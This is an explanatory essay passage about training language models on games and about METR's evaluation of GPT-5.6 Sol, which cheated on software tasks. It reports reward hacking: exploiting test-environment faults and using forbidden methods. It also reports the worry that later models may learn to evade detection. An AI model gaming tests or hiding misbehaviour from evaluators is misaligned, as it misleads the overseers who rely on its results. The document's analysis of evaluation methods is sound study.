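Games avoid the grading problem, which is one reason to train language models on them. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes language models trained by self-play on zero-sum games and presents this training as a way to encourage reasoning. Better results on mathematics problems after training only on games would be some evidence that the skill transfers outside the games. But in the negotiation game that Liao and colleagues studied, much of the improvement came from learning to follow the rules and reach a deal. A model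 that follows instructions more carefully could also score higher in mathematics without reasoning any better. A language model trained on chess might become much better at choosing moves and no better at anything else, as AlphaZero did.

### When the model cheats

Programming tasks look more like games, because a program can test whether the model's code works. But a model may pass the test without doing the task. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

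METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*. It gives the model software tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts:

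| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting cheating as success gives a time horizon of nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

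Discarding attempts at cheating also gives them a score, in effect. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 attempts at cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If METR discarded the cheating, the rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, the same as if each attempt at cheating had counted as 0.57 of a success. Discarding attempts also throws away information, and in METR's case it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

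Counting cheating as failure measures how often a model completes a task in the permitted way. This may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the test by any means, which is useful to someone worried about what else it might get past.

Fogel never had to make this choice, because his program let the networks play only on empty squares. But in an open-ended task, nobody can list every forbidden move in advance. For example, the designers of CoastRunners hadn't planned for a boat that circled for points, but their scoring rules still assigned that behavior a score.

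If a developer used such tasks for training, how it treated cheating would affect the model's behaviour as well as its measured ability. Counting cheating as success would reinforce it, and discarding those attempts would do nothing to discourage it. Counting it as failure would penalise the cheating the developer detects but reward any it misses. METR has a related worry that future models showing much less bad behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol may have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better.
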